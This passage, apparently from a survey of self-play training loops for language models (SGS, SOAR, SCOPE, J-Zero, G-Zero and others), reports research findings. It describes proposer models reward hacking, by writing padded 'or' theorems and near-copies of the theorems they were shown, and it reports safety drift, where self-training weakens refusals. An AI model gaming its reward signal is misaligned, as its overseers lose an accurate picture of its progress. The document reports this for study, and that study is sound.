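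Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, measured variety in meaning instead. They had models write 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without human examples, the most varied model produced about 12 kinds. A pool of 175 human-written instructions contained 20, and a proposer that drew on the whole pool produced 29. Other ways of using the examples produced less variety, so how a system uses its human data matters as well as how much it has. They didn't train a solver on these questions, and they consider the effect of the amount of human data still unexplored.

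People can also use the examples to steer the loop. When Yu, Liang and colleagues drew human data from a single subject, the model usually improved most on test questions in that subject. Mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects. Mathematics and physics were strongly linked, as were business and economics.

Yu, Liang and colleagues claim only that R-Few delays the plateau, not that it removes it, and their run was short. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a related method, EasyRL, which starts from a small set of easy questions with answers and then labels harder ones itself. Yu, Mou and colleagues report that three rounds of EasyRL raised a 7B model's score from 45.3 to 50.6, and that further rounds added little or lowered it.

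### SPICE: documents instead of examples

SPICE (October 2025), from Meta and the National University of Singapore, gives the proposer a document instead of example questions. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The solver, the same model in another role, must answer without seeing the document. The reference answer therefore comes from outside the model instead of from the majority vote.

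One document gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the document states. A later question described a planet whose moon and star are the same sizes as our Moon and Sun. The moon is 374,000 km away and exactly covers the star during an eclipse, and the solver must calculate the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it is about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km.

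The proposer's reward for a valid question is

r = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02),

where V is the variance of the solver's results, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of eight answers are correct, V is 0.25 and the reward is 1. Two correct answers earn 0.82 and one earns 0.37. An invalid question costs the proposer 0.1. When Liu and colleagues put AZR's reward into the same loop, the 4B model's average over 11 tests fell from 44.9 to 40.7, a much larger effect than rewarding the proposer had in AZR itself.

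SPICE used 20,000 documents. On R-Few's nine tests, it averaged 51.4 at 4B and 55.4 at 8B. It beat R-Few with 5% human data on the smaller model but lost to it on the larger one. Yu and colleagues copied the SPICE and AZR scores from Liu and colleagues' paper instead of running the systems themselves. R-Zero's scores varied so much between the two groups that the comparison can't show which approach is better.

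Unlike R-Few, SPICE directly tests the effect of its outside material. Over the 11 tests, the 4B model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The choice of documents mattered too. Training on mathematical web pages alone gave 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 on general tests, whereas general documents alone gave 44.4 and 37.0.

### Whether documents count as human supervision

Liu and colleagues say SPICE needs "no human intervention, only a large unstructured corpus". Nobody wrote the documents specifically to train this model, nobody marked its answers, and using another thousand pages takes almost no new human work. But *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that SPICE "remains tied to human-produced corpora". VentureBeat likewise describes the documents as human experience captured in text. Any errors in the documents would carry over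 into the training, as with SENATOR's graph.

R-Few's human examples are more like these documents than the name suggests. Ma and colleagues began with about 5 million entries from websites such as Stack Exchange and educational portals. They went back to the original pages and removed questions without a clear human-written answer. Google's Gemini models then extracted about a million questions with short answers, labelled their subject and difficulty, and attempted each one eight times. Ma and colleagues discarded questions that Gemini always or never solved, along with mathematics below university level, which left about 230,000. People wrote the original questions and answers, mostly for other people, but Gemini models did much of the selection.

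Both systems therefore learn from human writing on the web. In R-Few, Gemini had already turned the pages into questions, while in SPICE the model being trained writes the questions itself. This saves people the work of preparing questions, but SPICE still relies on answers that people have written down. It is therefore a good way to reduce labelling work, but weak evidence that a model can improve without human knowledge. The figure of 2,300 examples likewise understates the human contribution to R-Few, which, like AZR, starts from a pretrained model.

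## Self-Guided Self-Play: a long training run on formal theorems

R-Few and SPICE get their right answers from text that people wrote. A loop that works on formal proofs doesn't need such answers, because a computer can check whether a new proof is correct. Bailey, Wen and colleagues built such a loop, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (April 2026). A proposer writes easier theorems related to ones the solver can't yet prove, and a third role, the guide, scores the new theorems for relevance and clarity.

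### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are usually so many steps that a computer has to check them. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians, and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics.

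The sum from the earlier example looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem three_digit_sum : 478 + 356 = 834 := by norm_num
```

The text before `:=` is the statement, and the text after it is the proof, in this case an instruction to work out the arithmetic. If the statement ended in 724, Lean would reject this proof and any other proof of it. R-Zero's majority vote, by contrast, would accept 724 if enough attempts agreed on it.

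Every proof has to pass a small program called the kernel, so a bug there could let a false theorem through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers spiked in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner recommends checking important proofs with several independently written checkers, but has not seen a model try to exploit a bug unless someone asked it to. For a training loop, kernel bugs are a small risk compared with R-Zero's wrong labels.

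Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's large release of mathematics papers, readers need to run several tests before they trust AI-written Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main result. The target theorems in SGS could have the same fault because models translated them from ordinary language, whereas a practice theorem invented by a proposer has no original to misrepresent.

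In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's model Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day, computers had checked all 17 million lines of the proof, far more than anyone could have read. This was a single proof rather than a training loop.

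### One round of SGS

All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and the proposer then train separately, while the guide stays fixed.

In each round, the proposer writes one easier, related theorem for each target theorem that the solver has never proved. Suppose a target is an inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle. The proposer might write the same inequality with the extra assumption that a ≤ b ≤ c. This is a useful step because a proof of the target can treat each order of the sides as a separate case. By round 195 of the main run, the proposer was writing theorems much like this one.

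The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks them all. Training then makes the solver more likely to produce the correct proofs, but only for theorems with a solve rate of at most one half, so the solver doesn't keep training on what it already does well. If an invented theorem is false, all eight attempts fail, so the solver learns nothing from it and the proposer gets no reward.

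The proposer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve depends on the solve rate s. It is 0 if s is 0 or among the highest 30% of solve rates in the round, and 1 − s otherwise. The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. Its score is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

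except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score 0.

Suppose the solver proves the triangle theorem in two of its eight attempts, and this solve rate is not among the highest in the round. R_solve is then 0.75. If the guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 out of a possible 7. If the guide had rated the complexity at 3, the reward would have been 0. Multiplying the two terms prevents the proposer from making up for a convoluted theorem by getting the difficulty right, which it could do if they were added. Before training the proposer, a program rescales all the rewards in the round to lie between 0 and 1.

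The formula penalizes low relevance less heavily. A simple theorem unrelated to the target can still get a guide score of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and it earns 3.5 if the solver proves it once in eight attempts. A simple theorem that is directly useful, with a relevance of 4, also earns 3.5 if the solver proves it half the time. In practice the guide's scores were high from the start, probably because the proposer's instructions already include the target and ask for something that would help prove it.

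### What 200 rounds achieved

The solver worked on 3,323 targets. Bailey and colleagues count a target as solved if the solver has proved it in any round so far. This measures progress on a fixed list that the solver also trains on, not skill on new theorems. A running total can't fall, so it could hide a decline like R-Zero's. But the share of targets that the solver proved in each round's eight attempts also rose steadily, so the solver wasn't forgetting what it had learned.

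For comparison, the researchers trained the same model by plain reinforcement learning, with the same training rule but no invented theorems. After 4 million attempts, it had proved 1,977 targets (59%) and left 1,346 unproved. SGS proved almost a tenth of those 1,346 in 8 million attempts. This comparison favours SGS, which had twice as many attempts and is judged here only on theorems the other method had failed to prove.

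A fairer comparison uses the ceiling that each method seems to be approaching. Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of targets solved after C attempts:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R_0 is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% above the ceiling for plain reinforcement learning. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling typically moved by about 1.1%, so the difference is unlikely to come from the fitting. SGS also passed the reinforcement learning ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on extrapolating the SGS curve.

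After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had solved more of the target theorems than the 671B version of the same prover had with four attempts at each. But the 7B model had made roughly 1,500 attempts at each theorem and had trained on its successes. The result shows how far a small model can get on a fixed list of theorems with a lot of computing power, but not that it would do better than the larger model on theorems neither has seen.

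### Why the proposer wrote "or" statements

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run without the guide, so that the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to write long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Eventually over 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

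An "or" statement is true if any one of its claims is true. Suppose the proposer joins one easy claim to five irrelevant ones. The solver only has to prove the easy claim, but it first has to find it in a long, confusing statement. It will probably fail often and succeed occasionally, which is the pattern R_solve rewards. The solver then practices untangling statements instead of doing the mathematics the target needs.

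This is reward hacking by the proposer. The solve rate was supposed to indicate that a theorem would teach the solver something, but the proposer learned to get the right solve rate with theorems that didn't. Lean's checks don't prevent this, because the theorems are true and the proofs are valid. Without the guide, the solver had far more provable theorems to train on but solved fewer targets.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, explain why a growing number of proved theorems isn't enough. They treat theorems as points in a network, linking two if any prover would find them about equally hard. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, a loop that keeps moving to neighbouring theorems can prove exponentially more each round. But these theorems could all be variations on one idea, such as ever longer arithmetic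 problems. Chen and Li therefore propose rewarding a proposer for theorems that bring many different new ones within a few steps.

Removing the guide from SGS lowered the fitted ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit, although the version with the guide was ahead throughout. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues took away both the targets and the guide, the loop did no better than plain reinforcement learning. With a proposer that saw the targets but was never trained, the result fell between plain reinforcement learning and full SGS, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer could write.

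The loop can also fail on the solver's side. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a training rule related to GRPO, its proofs quickly lost variety, and it began proving most theorems either every time or never. Neither kind of theorem earns the proposer a reward, so the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without invented theorems.

### What people and other models supplied

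The targets were mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that models had translated into Lean. A bad translation can make a theorem impossible to prove, so Bailey and colleagues used other models to filter the list. One prover removed theorems it could prove more than half the time. A stronger one removed more of the easy theorems, along with any it could disprove. The researchers then drew 5,000 at random, and GPT-5 mini rejected about a third of these as unprovable. It kept the uncertain cases, so some of the final 3,323 may be false, in which case no method could prove them all.

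Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote 2,048 sample reviews to teach the guide the right format, which it had produced only 55% of the time.

People also wrote the guide's instructions. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and told the guide to give lower scores to theorems with the faults they saw. The final instructions list conclusions with many unrelated "or" clauses as a fault. So people had noticed this trick, and the guide applied their judgment in every round. If a proposer finds a trick that the instructions don't mention, someone may have to read its theorems and revise the instructions again. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and they suggest training it on which invented theorems soon led to a proof of their target.

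### Other ways to choose stepping stones

The guide in SGS judges whether a practice task looks useful. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues instead train a solver on the tasks and measure whether it improves (*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, ICML 2026). *CompassPlay* (September 2026) describes a way to estimate that improvement with less compute. Shin, Chen and colleagues build hard tasks out of easy ones, without a proposer (*Compositional Self-Improvement*, 2026).

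| Method | What makes a task count as useful | Answers to the practice tasks | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | The guide's score and the solve rate | Proofs that Lean accepts | Original problems and the guide's instructions |
| Sundaram and colleagues' SOAR | The solver's gain on hard problems | The proposer's own answers, often wrong | Hard problems with answer keys |
| CompassPlay on Lean theorems | Similarity to the update from a proved target | Proofs that Lean accepts | The same original problems as in SGS |
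| Compositional self-improvement | It combines tasks the model can already do | The model's answers to the parts, joined by a rule | Ways to split tasks and join answers |

### Paying for measured progress

Sundaram and colleagues built SOAR for problems in the dead zone. They took competition problems that the small model Llama-3.2-3B had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The proposer, which they call the teacher, is a second copy of that model. It writes sets of 64 questions with answers but never sees the hard problems.

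A copy of the solver trains on each set for ten steps and then attempts 64 of the hard problems. Every question in the set receives the gain in accuracy as its reward. If the solver got one hard problem right before training and three after it, each of the 64 questions in the set earns 2/64, or about 0.03. The copy is then usually discarded. But if the average reward over three steps passes 0.01, the best copy becomes the new solver, and the proposer has to improve on that solver.

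Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh solvers on the questions that had led to such promotions, together with the hard problems. These solvers had an 18.9% chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts at hard problems held back for testing from the MATH benchmark. Solvers trained on hard problems alone had a 9.6% chance, and four times as many attempts per problem during training added only 2.8 points. Real, easier problems still worked better. The invented questions achieved about 75% of the gain from adding MATH's full set of 6,750 training problems.

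Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of the questions had fully correct answers. One question asked for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which doesn't determine x, and gave the answer as 2. When the researchers rewarded the proposer for medium difficulty instead, 55% of its answers were correct, but its questions helped less. They covered the equivalent of about 11 distinct ideas, versus 32 to 35 for proposers rewarded for progress. One of the three proposers rewarded for medium difficulty produced questions that taught the solver almost nothing.

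Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers. Wrong labels can still do harm in other loops. SOAR's solver saw at most a few hundred invented questions and also trained on real problems with correct answers, whereas R-Zero's solver has only its own labels. SOAR's result therefore probably applies to getting a stuck solver started, and not to long training on wrong answers.

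### Comparing the direction of updates

Training a copy of the solver for every set of questions is expensive. CompassPlay instead uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error on a task would change with each parameter. The proposer's reward is high if its task and a set of reference problems would push the parameters in the same direction:

r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖),

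where g is the gradient for the new task and g_ref the one for the reference problems. In a model with just two parameters, g = (4, 3) and g_ref = (3, 4) would give 24/25 = 0.96, so a small training step on the task should also help with the reference problems. If g were (−4, 3), the reward would be 0, and the step would make almost no difference to them.

*CompassPlay* tests this reward in AZR's coding loop, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The reward beat AZR's own by an average of 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics over three runs. The mathematics score varied by about 2.9 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. A single run with no proposer reward scored 48.0 in mathematics, about the same as the 47.7 with AZR's reward. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that rewarding the proposer added little.

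The 200-step runs took 95 hours of GPU time on average, while 20 steps of SOAR took 109. SOAR's coding score also ended below its starting point, but this result came from one run of a reconstruction that differed from the original in five ways. The run is better evidence of how much GPU time SOAR needs than of how well it works.

A second experiment used the 3,323 theorems from SGS. The proposer saw a target that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof was the reference. The proposer learned to copy the theorem, which is the easiest way to match its gradient. By round 75, up to 96% of the proposer's usable theorems were near-copies of the ones it had seen, many with only the names changed. As with the "or" statements, Lean accepted the proofs and the reward was high.

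To stop the copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words and symbols the two statements have in common. A near-copy with a gradient similarity of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.095, while a new theorem with a similarity of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 gets 0.35. The share of near-copies fell below 0.5%. The loop then solved the same number of targets with 40% less GPU time than a loop that rewarded difficulty alone. After 150 rounds, it had solved 2,031 targets and the other loop had solved 2,010. These results, from one run of each loop, suggest that the change speeds up progress but hardly raises the number of targets the loop can eventually solve.

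### Building hard answers from easy parts

Shin and colleagues' method (November 2026) starts from tasks the model can already do. A model that can add 11 + 22 and 33 + 44 can write the answers, 33 and 77, side by side to get 1133 + 2244 = 3377. It trains on many such sums, learns to do longer ones directly, and uses those as parts in the next round. A very small model that had learned sums of three to seven digits reached 23 digits in eight rounds. Training on its own direct answers to the longer sums brought little or no improvement.

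One of the three ways the method can fail is that the parts are wrong. In a task about finding routes through connected rooms, a model that started out solving 99.4% of single rooms ended with 80.9% accuracy on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

The rule for joining the parts can also fail when the parts are correct. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the right answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry over. Shin and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels is at most ε + ξ, where ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong and ξ is the chance that the rule fails with correct parts. If two parts are each wrong 5% of the time and the rule fails 2% of the time, at most 12% of the labels are wrong. In formal mathematics, Lean would catch an invalid join, because it checks the finished proof as well as the parts.

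Even when every label is right, the training tasks may leave out some kinds of cases. Shin and colleagues had a model find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule for combining the answers takes the longer of the two separate runs, which gives four. A filter can discard such cases, but then the training data has no runs that cross the join. The model got almost none of these right when the run was three or more symbols longer than any in the parts. With sums, the filter removed every example with a carry across the join, but the model still learned to handle such carries, perhaps because it had trained on carries elsewhere in the number.

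Imperfect labels can be enough to start reinforcement learning. On chains of five text operations, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. After a short round of training on joined answers, only 77% of which were correct, the model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and it then improved steadily. In all of these experiments, people supplied the rules for splitting and joining, and Shin and colleagues leave open how a model could find such rules itself.

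## SCOPE and J-Zero: training on tasks with no single correct answer

No program can check the quality of an essay or a piece of advice the way Lean checks a proof. A majority vote among the model's answers doesn't help either, because eight essays on the same subject will all be different. Training loops for such tasks therefore usually use a language model as the judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the training.

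### A model that grades itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both answer requests and grade the answers. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the example grades, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new request. It graded each answer three times on a five-point scale, with points for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity, and the answer's score was the average of the three grades. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one.

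With GPT-4 comparing the answers, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before any self-grading, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grades also came to match human rankings more closely. Its mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve, and Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Suppose someone asks how to store fresh basil. One answer says to stand the stems in water at room temperature, which works. A longer, neater answer recommends the fridge, where the leaves turn black. If the model gives the short answer 3 points and the long one 4, DPO makes the bad advice more probable. Averaging three grades evens out random variation, but not a consistent bias toward long answers. DPO also uses only the order of the grades, so grading the worse answer half a point higher has the same effect as grading it three points higher.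 Because the same parameters produce the answers and the grades, training on this mistake also affects how the model grades the next round.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces one overall grade with several narrower questions. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

g = Σ w_k b_k / Σ w_k,

where b_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75. Somebody has to write the rubric, though, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume it already exists.

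In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, May 2026), a model writes the rubric from a source document. The proposer, the solver and the judge all start as copies of one model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The proposer gets a Wikipedia article and a type of task: a long-form question, a summary, a plan or a formal piece of writing. It makes one to three searches and writes a task. The judge, which never changes, checks that the task is related to the article and that a reader could tell which people or places it means. The judge then writes a rubric of three to five criteria based on the article. The solver sees only the task, but it can also search Wikipedia.

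One article covers David Tuckman's plans for Bellevue, Washington. He proposed a $150 million arena in 2001 and bought a basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003 to be its main tenant. The task is to summarise the events behind the arena project and the franchise. The judge's criteria require the summary to include the arena's cost and proposal date, the franchise's price and purchase date, and the link between the arena and the team. A solver that writes a fluent summary without looking anything up will fail most of these criteria.

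### SCOPE's two information conditions

Kwan and colleagues give two conditions for the solver to have something to learn. The task q must depend on the document d:

I(q; d) > 0,

where I is shared information, as in Wang and colleagues' proof about closed loops. If the proposer asked for an essay on leadership whatever the article, this would be zero. The rubric G must also contain something from the document that the task doesn't give away:

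I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d) > 0.

H is the uncertainty about the rubric. Suppose someone who knows only the Tuckman task thinks 16 rubrics are equally likely, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. Reading the article narrows them to two equally likely rubrics, or 1 bit. The gap is then 3 bits, which the solver has to close by searching.

Neither condition ensures that the hidden information is worth learning. For example, a rubric that required the article's third word would satisfy both. But an experiment with judges of different sizes supports the second condition. For the Tuckman task, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote criteria such as identifying the key events, which anyone could have written from the task alone. Using a judge of that size to write the rubrics lowered the solver's average score by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion-parameter judge raised it by only 0.5. Varying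 the size of the model that marked the answers between 4 and 32 billion parameters made a difference of at most 0.7 points.

The proposer's reward for difficulty has the same form as R-Zero's, 1 − 2|g − 1/2|, but g is now the solver's average rubric score over eight attempts. Unlike right-or-wrong scores, rubric scores can average 0.5 even when they are all the same. If all eight attempts meet the same two of four criteria, the proposer gets the full reward, but there are no differences in quality for GRPO to train on. Selecting tasks by the spread of the scores would avoid this.

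### Gains by round

Kwan and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks for research reports, planning, health advice, creative writing and other open-ended work, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts with rubrics from stronger models.

| Average score | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
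| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

SCOPE roughly matched the results from curated prompts, though it needed more computing power. Part of the first-round gain came from the models learning the format for repeated searches. For Qwen2.5 and OLMo, the first round accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. Qwen3 trained for three more rounds and reached 44.8, but its gain per round shrank to 0.4 points.

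The solvers also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions with known answers, so they had not just learned to write answers that a judge scores highly. To see what had changed in Qwen3, the researchers combined the searches of one version with the answer-writing of another. On questions that need several linked facts, the third-round searches added 3.6 points and the third-round writing added 0.9. On simple factual questions, the searches added 0.6 points and the writing added 2.7.

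The proposer had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it after the first round, Qwen3 gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4, because the frozen proposer's tasks had become too easy. In the first round, the proposer asked which hurricane the cargo ship El Faro was near when it sank. By the third round, the proposer asked whether the sinking was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure, and answering that requires the investigation's findings.

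SCOPE needed two safeguards, a penalty on long answers and checks on the proposed tasks. The judge tends to score long answers higher, so SCOPE multiplies the rubric score by a factor that falls from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0.05 at 2,048. Without this penalty, Qwen3 cut its reasoning short to make room for longer answers, and its score fell to 32.8 in round three. When the task checks were removed instead, the proposer began to write generic tasks that ignored the article, and the score fell to 37.4. Both scores are below the model's starting score, but neither problem was obvious after two rounds.

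### J-Zero: training the judge

SCOPE's judge stays the same while the solver improves, but *J-Zero* (August 2026) trains the judge as well. It does this using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how they were produced. Training the judge on its own grades instead could reinforce its biases.

In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, since only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer built up in parts counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. For a family's week in Paris, the proposer might split the task into transport, hotels, activities and restaurants. The solver deals with each, and the proposer combines the results. Training then lowers

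−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)),

where J is the judge's score for an answer to task x, y⁺ is the supposedly better answer, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the judge scores the better answer one point too low, the loss is 1.31. If it scores it one point higher, the loss is 0.31.

These pairs were often in the wrong order at first. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds, only about 55% of the judge's first training pairs were in the right order. The combined answers won most comparisons from round four on, and later won 70% to 80%. This fits the timing of the gains, because a version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off.

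After ten rounds, a 4B Qwen3 model's average score on open-ended tests had risen from 9.6 to 20.8, while the version with a frozen judge reached 16.4. About two-thirds of the model's gain came from AlpacaEval, a broad test of everyday requests, and it gained less than two points on the harder Arena-Hard. On mathematics and other tests with checkable answers, its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4. The frozen-judge version again achieved most of the gain, reaching 52.7.

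The "zero data" in J-Zero's full title also doesn't count the data used to train its judge beforehand. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a finished reward model trained on preference data that people and AI curated. This is J-Zero's main link to human opinion, and it probably explains much of the improvement in the Qwen models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. When the same method was used on a Llama model that already had this training, its average score on open-ended tasks rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

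### G-Zero: hints instead of a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) removes the judge. The proposer writes a request and a hint. One example in the proposer's instructions asks for a resignation email, with a hint to give thanks for specific experiences instead of general ones. The solver answers with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

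The proposer's reward is based on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its unaided answer a:

δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)].

Here π is the solver's probability for each of the answer's T tokens, q is the request and h is the hint. If the average log-probability is −0.60 without the hint and −0.65 with it, δ is 0.05, which is typical of the pairs used in training. The proposer loses reward for long hints and repeated requests. G-Zero then trains the solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint that changes the answer a lot may have revealed the solution.

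But a high δ shows only that a hint changed the model's answer, not that it improved it. A hint to write the resignation email in rhyme would also make the unaided answer less probable, and G-Zero would teach the model to prefer the rhyming version. Apart from the instructions people wrote for the proposer, nothing outside the model determines which answer is better. Huang and colleagues prove that the loop can approach the best possible solver, but their bound includes a term for pairs in which the worse answer is ranked higher, so the result is only useful if the hints usually help.

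The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and four of the seven scores come from a single instruction-following test. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen's fell slightly. Qwen's clearest gains were in competition mathematics, where Qwen models have improved under many kinds of training.

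### Safety drift

Training can also weaken a model's refusals even when none of the tasks are harmful, a problem known as safety drift. Shao and colleagues had found this in the released AZR models. To look for the cause, they trained a fresh model to imitate the correct solutions from an AZR run. It behaved safely in 52.3% of tests, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by AZR's reinforcement learning. So imitating solutions to coding puzzles can be enough to make a model less safe.

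In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small assistant models for 500 steps with AZR and another self-training method, and tested them on 520 harmful requests during training. The share of requests the models refused fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. Their remedy is to identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which make up less than 2% of the total, and penalise changes to them during training.

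*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses feedback from an outside model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 that reviews the tasks, reasoning, code and results of AZR and R-Zero during training. Its comments identify errors and risks without giving solutions, and a summary of them goes into the instructions for the next step.

The two main measures of safety were the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response and resistance to reward hacking in 41 invented cases. In some of these cases, the model receives records in which customer-service agents got high ratings for unconditional refunds and low ones for following company policy, and then has to deal with a new customer.

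| Percent | Harmful responses: before | Self-trained | With ANCHOR | Resistance: before | Self-trained | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, Coder 3B | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| AZR, 7B | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| AZR, Coder 7B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| AZR, Coder 14B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
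| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

The drift varied across the six models. Harmful responses became more common in three and less common in the other three, while resistance to reward hacking fell in five. ANCHOR undid nearly all of the rise in harmful responses in the 14B Coder model, but less than a fifth of it in the 3B one. It had its largest effect on the 8B R-Zero model, which rose from 14 to 30 of the 41 cases. Fixed safety instructions without feedback raised that model only to 18.

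This lowered five of the six models' scores in either mathematics or coding, compared with self-training alone, but no model's score fell in both. The largest drops were 1.8 points in mathematics for the 4B R-Zero model and 0.9 in coding for the 8B one. All these scores were still higher than before self-training. Reviewing 30–40% of the material gave most of the benefit.

Shi and colleagues did not test ANCHOR on open-ended training. In a safety test, J-Zero's judge still picked the better answer almost 99% of the time, but that doesn't show how J-Zero's solver would respond to a harmful request.

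### What people still decide

SCOPE bases its grading rubrics on source documents. Its researchers chose a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an answer can lose marks for being more up to date than the article. They also chose the four types of task. Without the writing tasks, Qwen3 scored 8.1 points lower on creative writing.

People also decide what a rubric looks like. SCOPE's instructions limit each criterion to one sentence of about 25 words, with one requirement specific to the task. The judge labels each criterion as critical, important or a bonus, but training weights them all equally. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026) instructs the model to avoid general criteria such as clarity. Rules like these make marking more reliable, but they favour easily checked facts over qualities such as a persuasive argument or good style.

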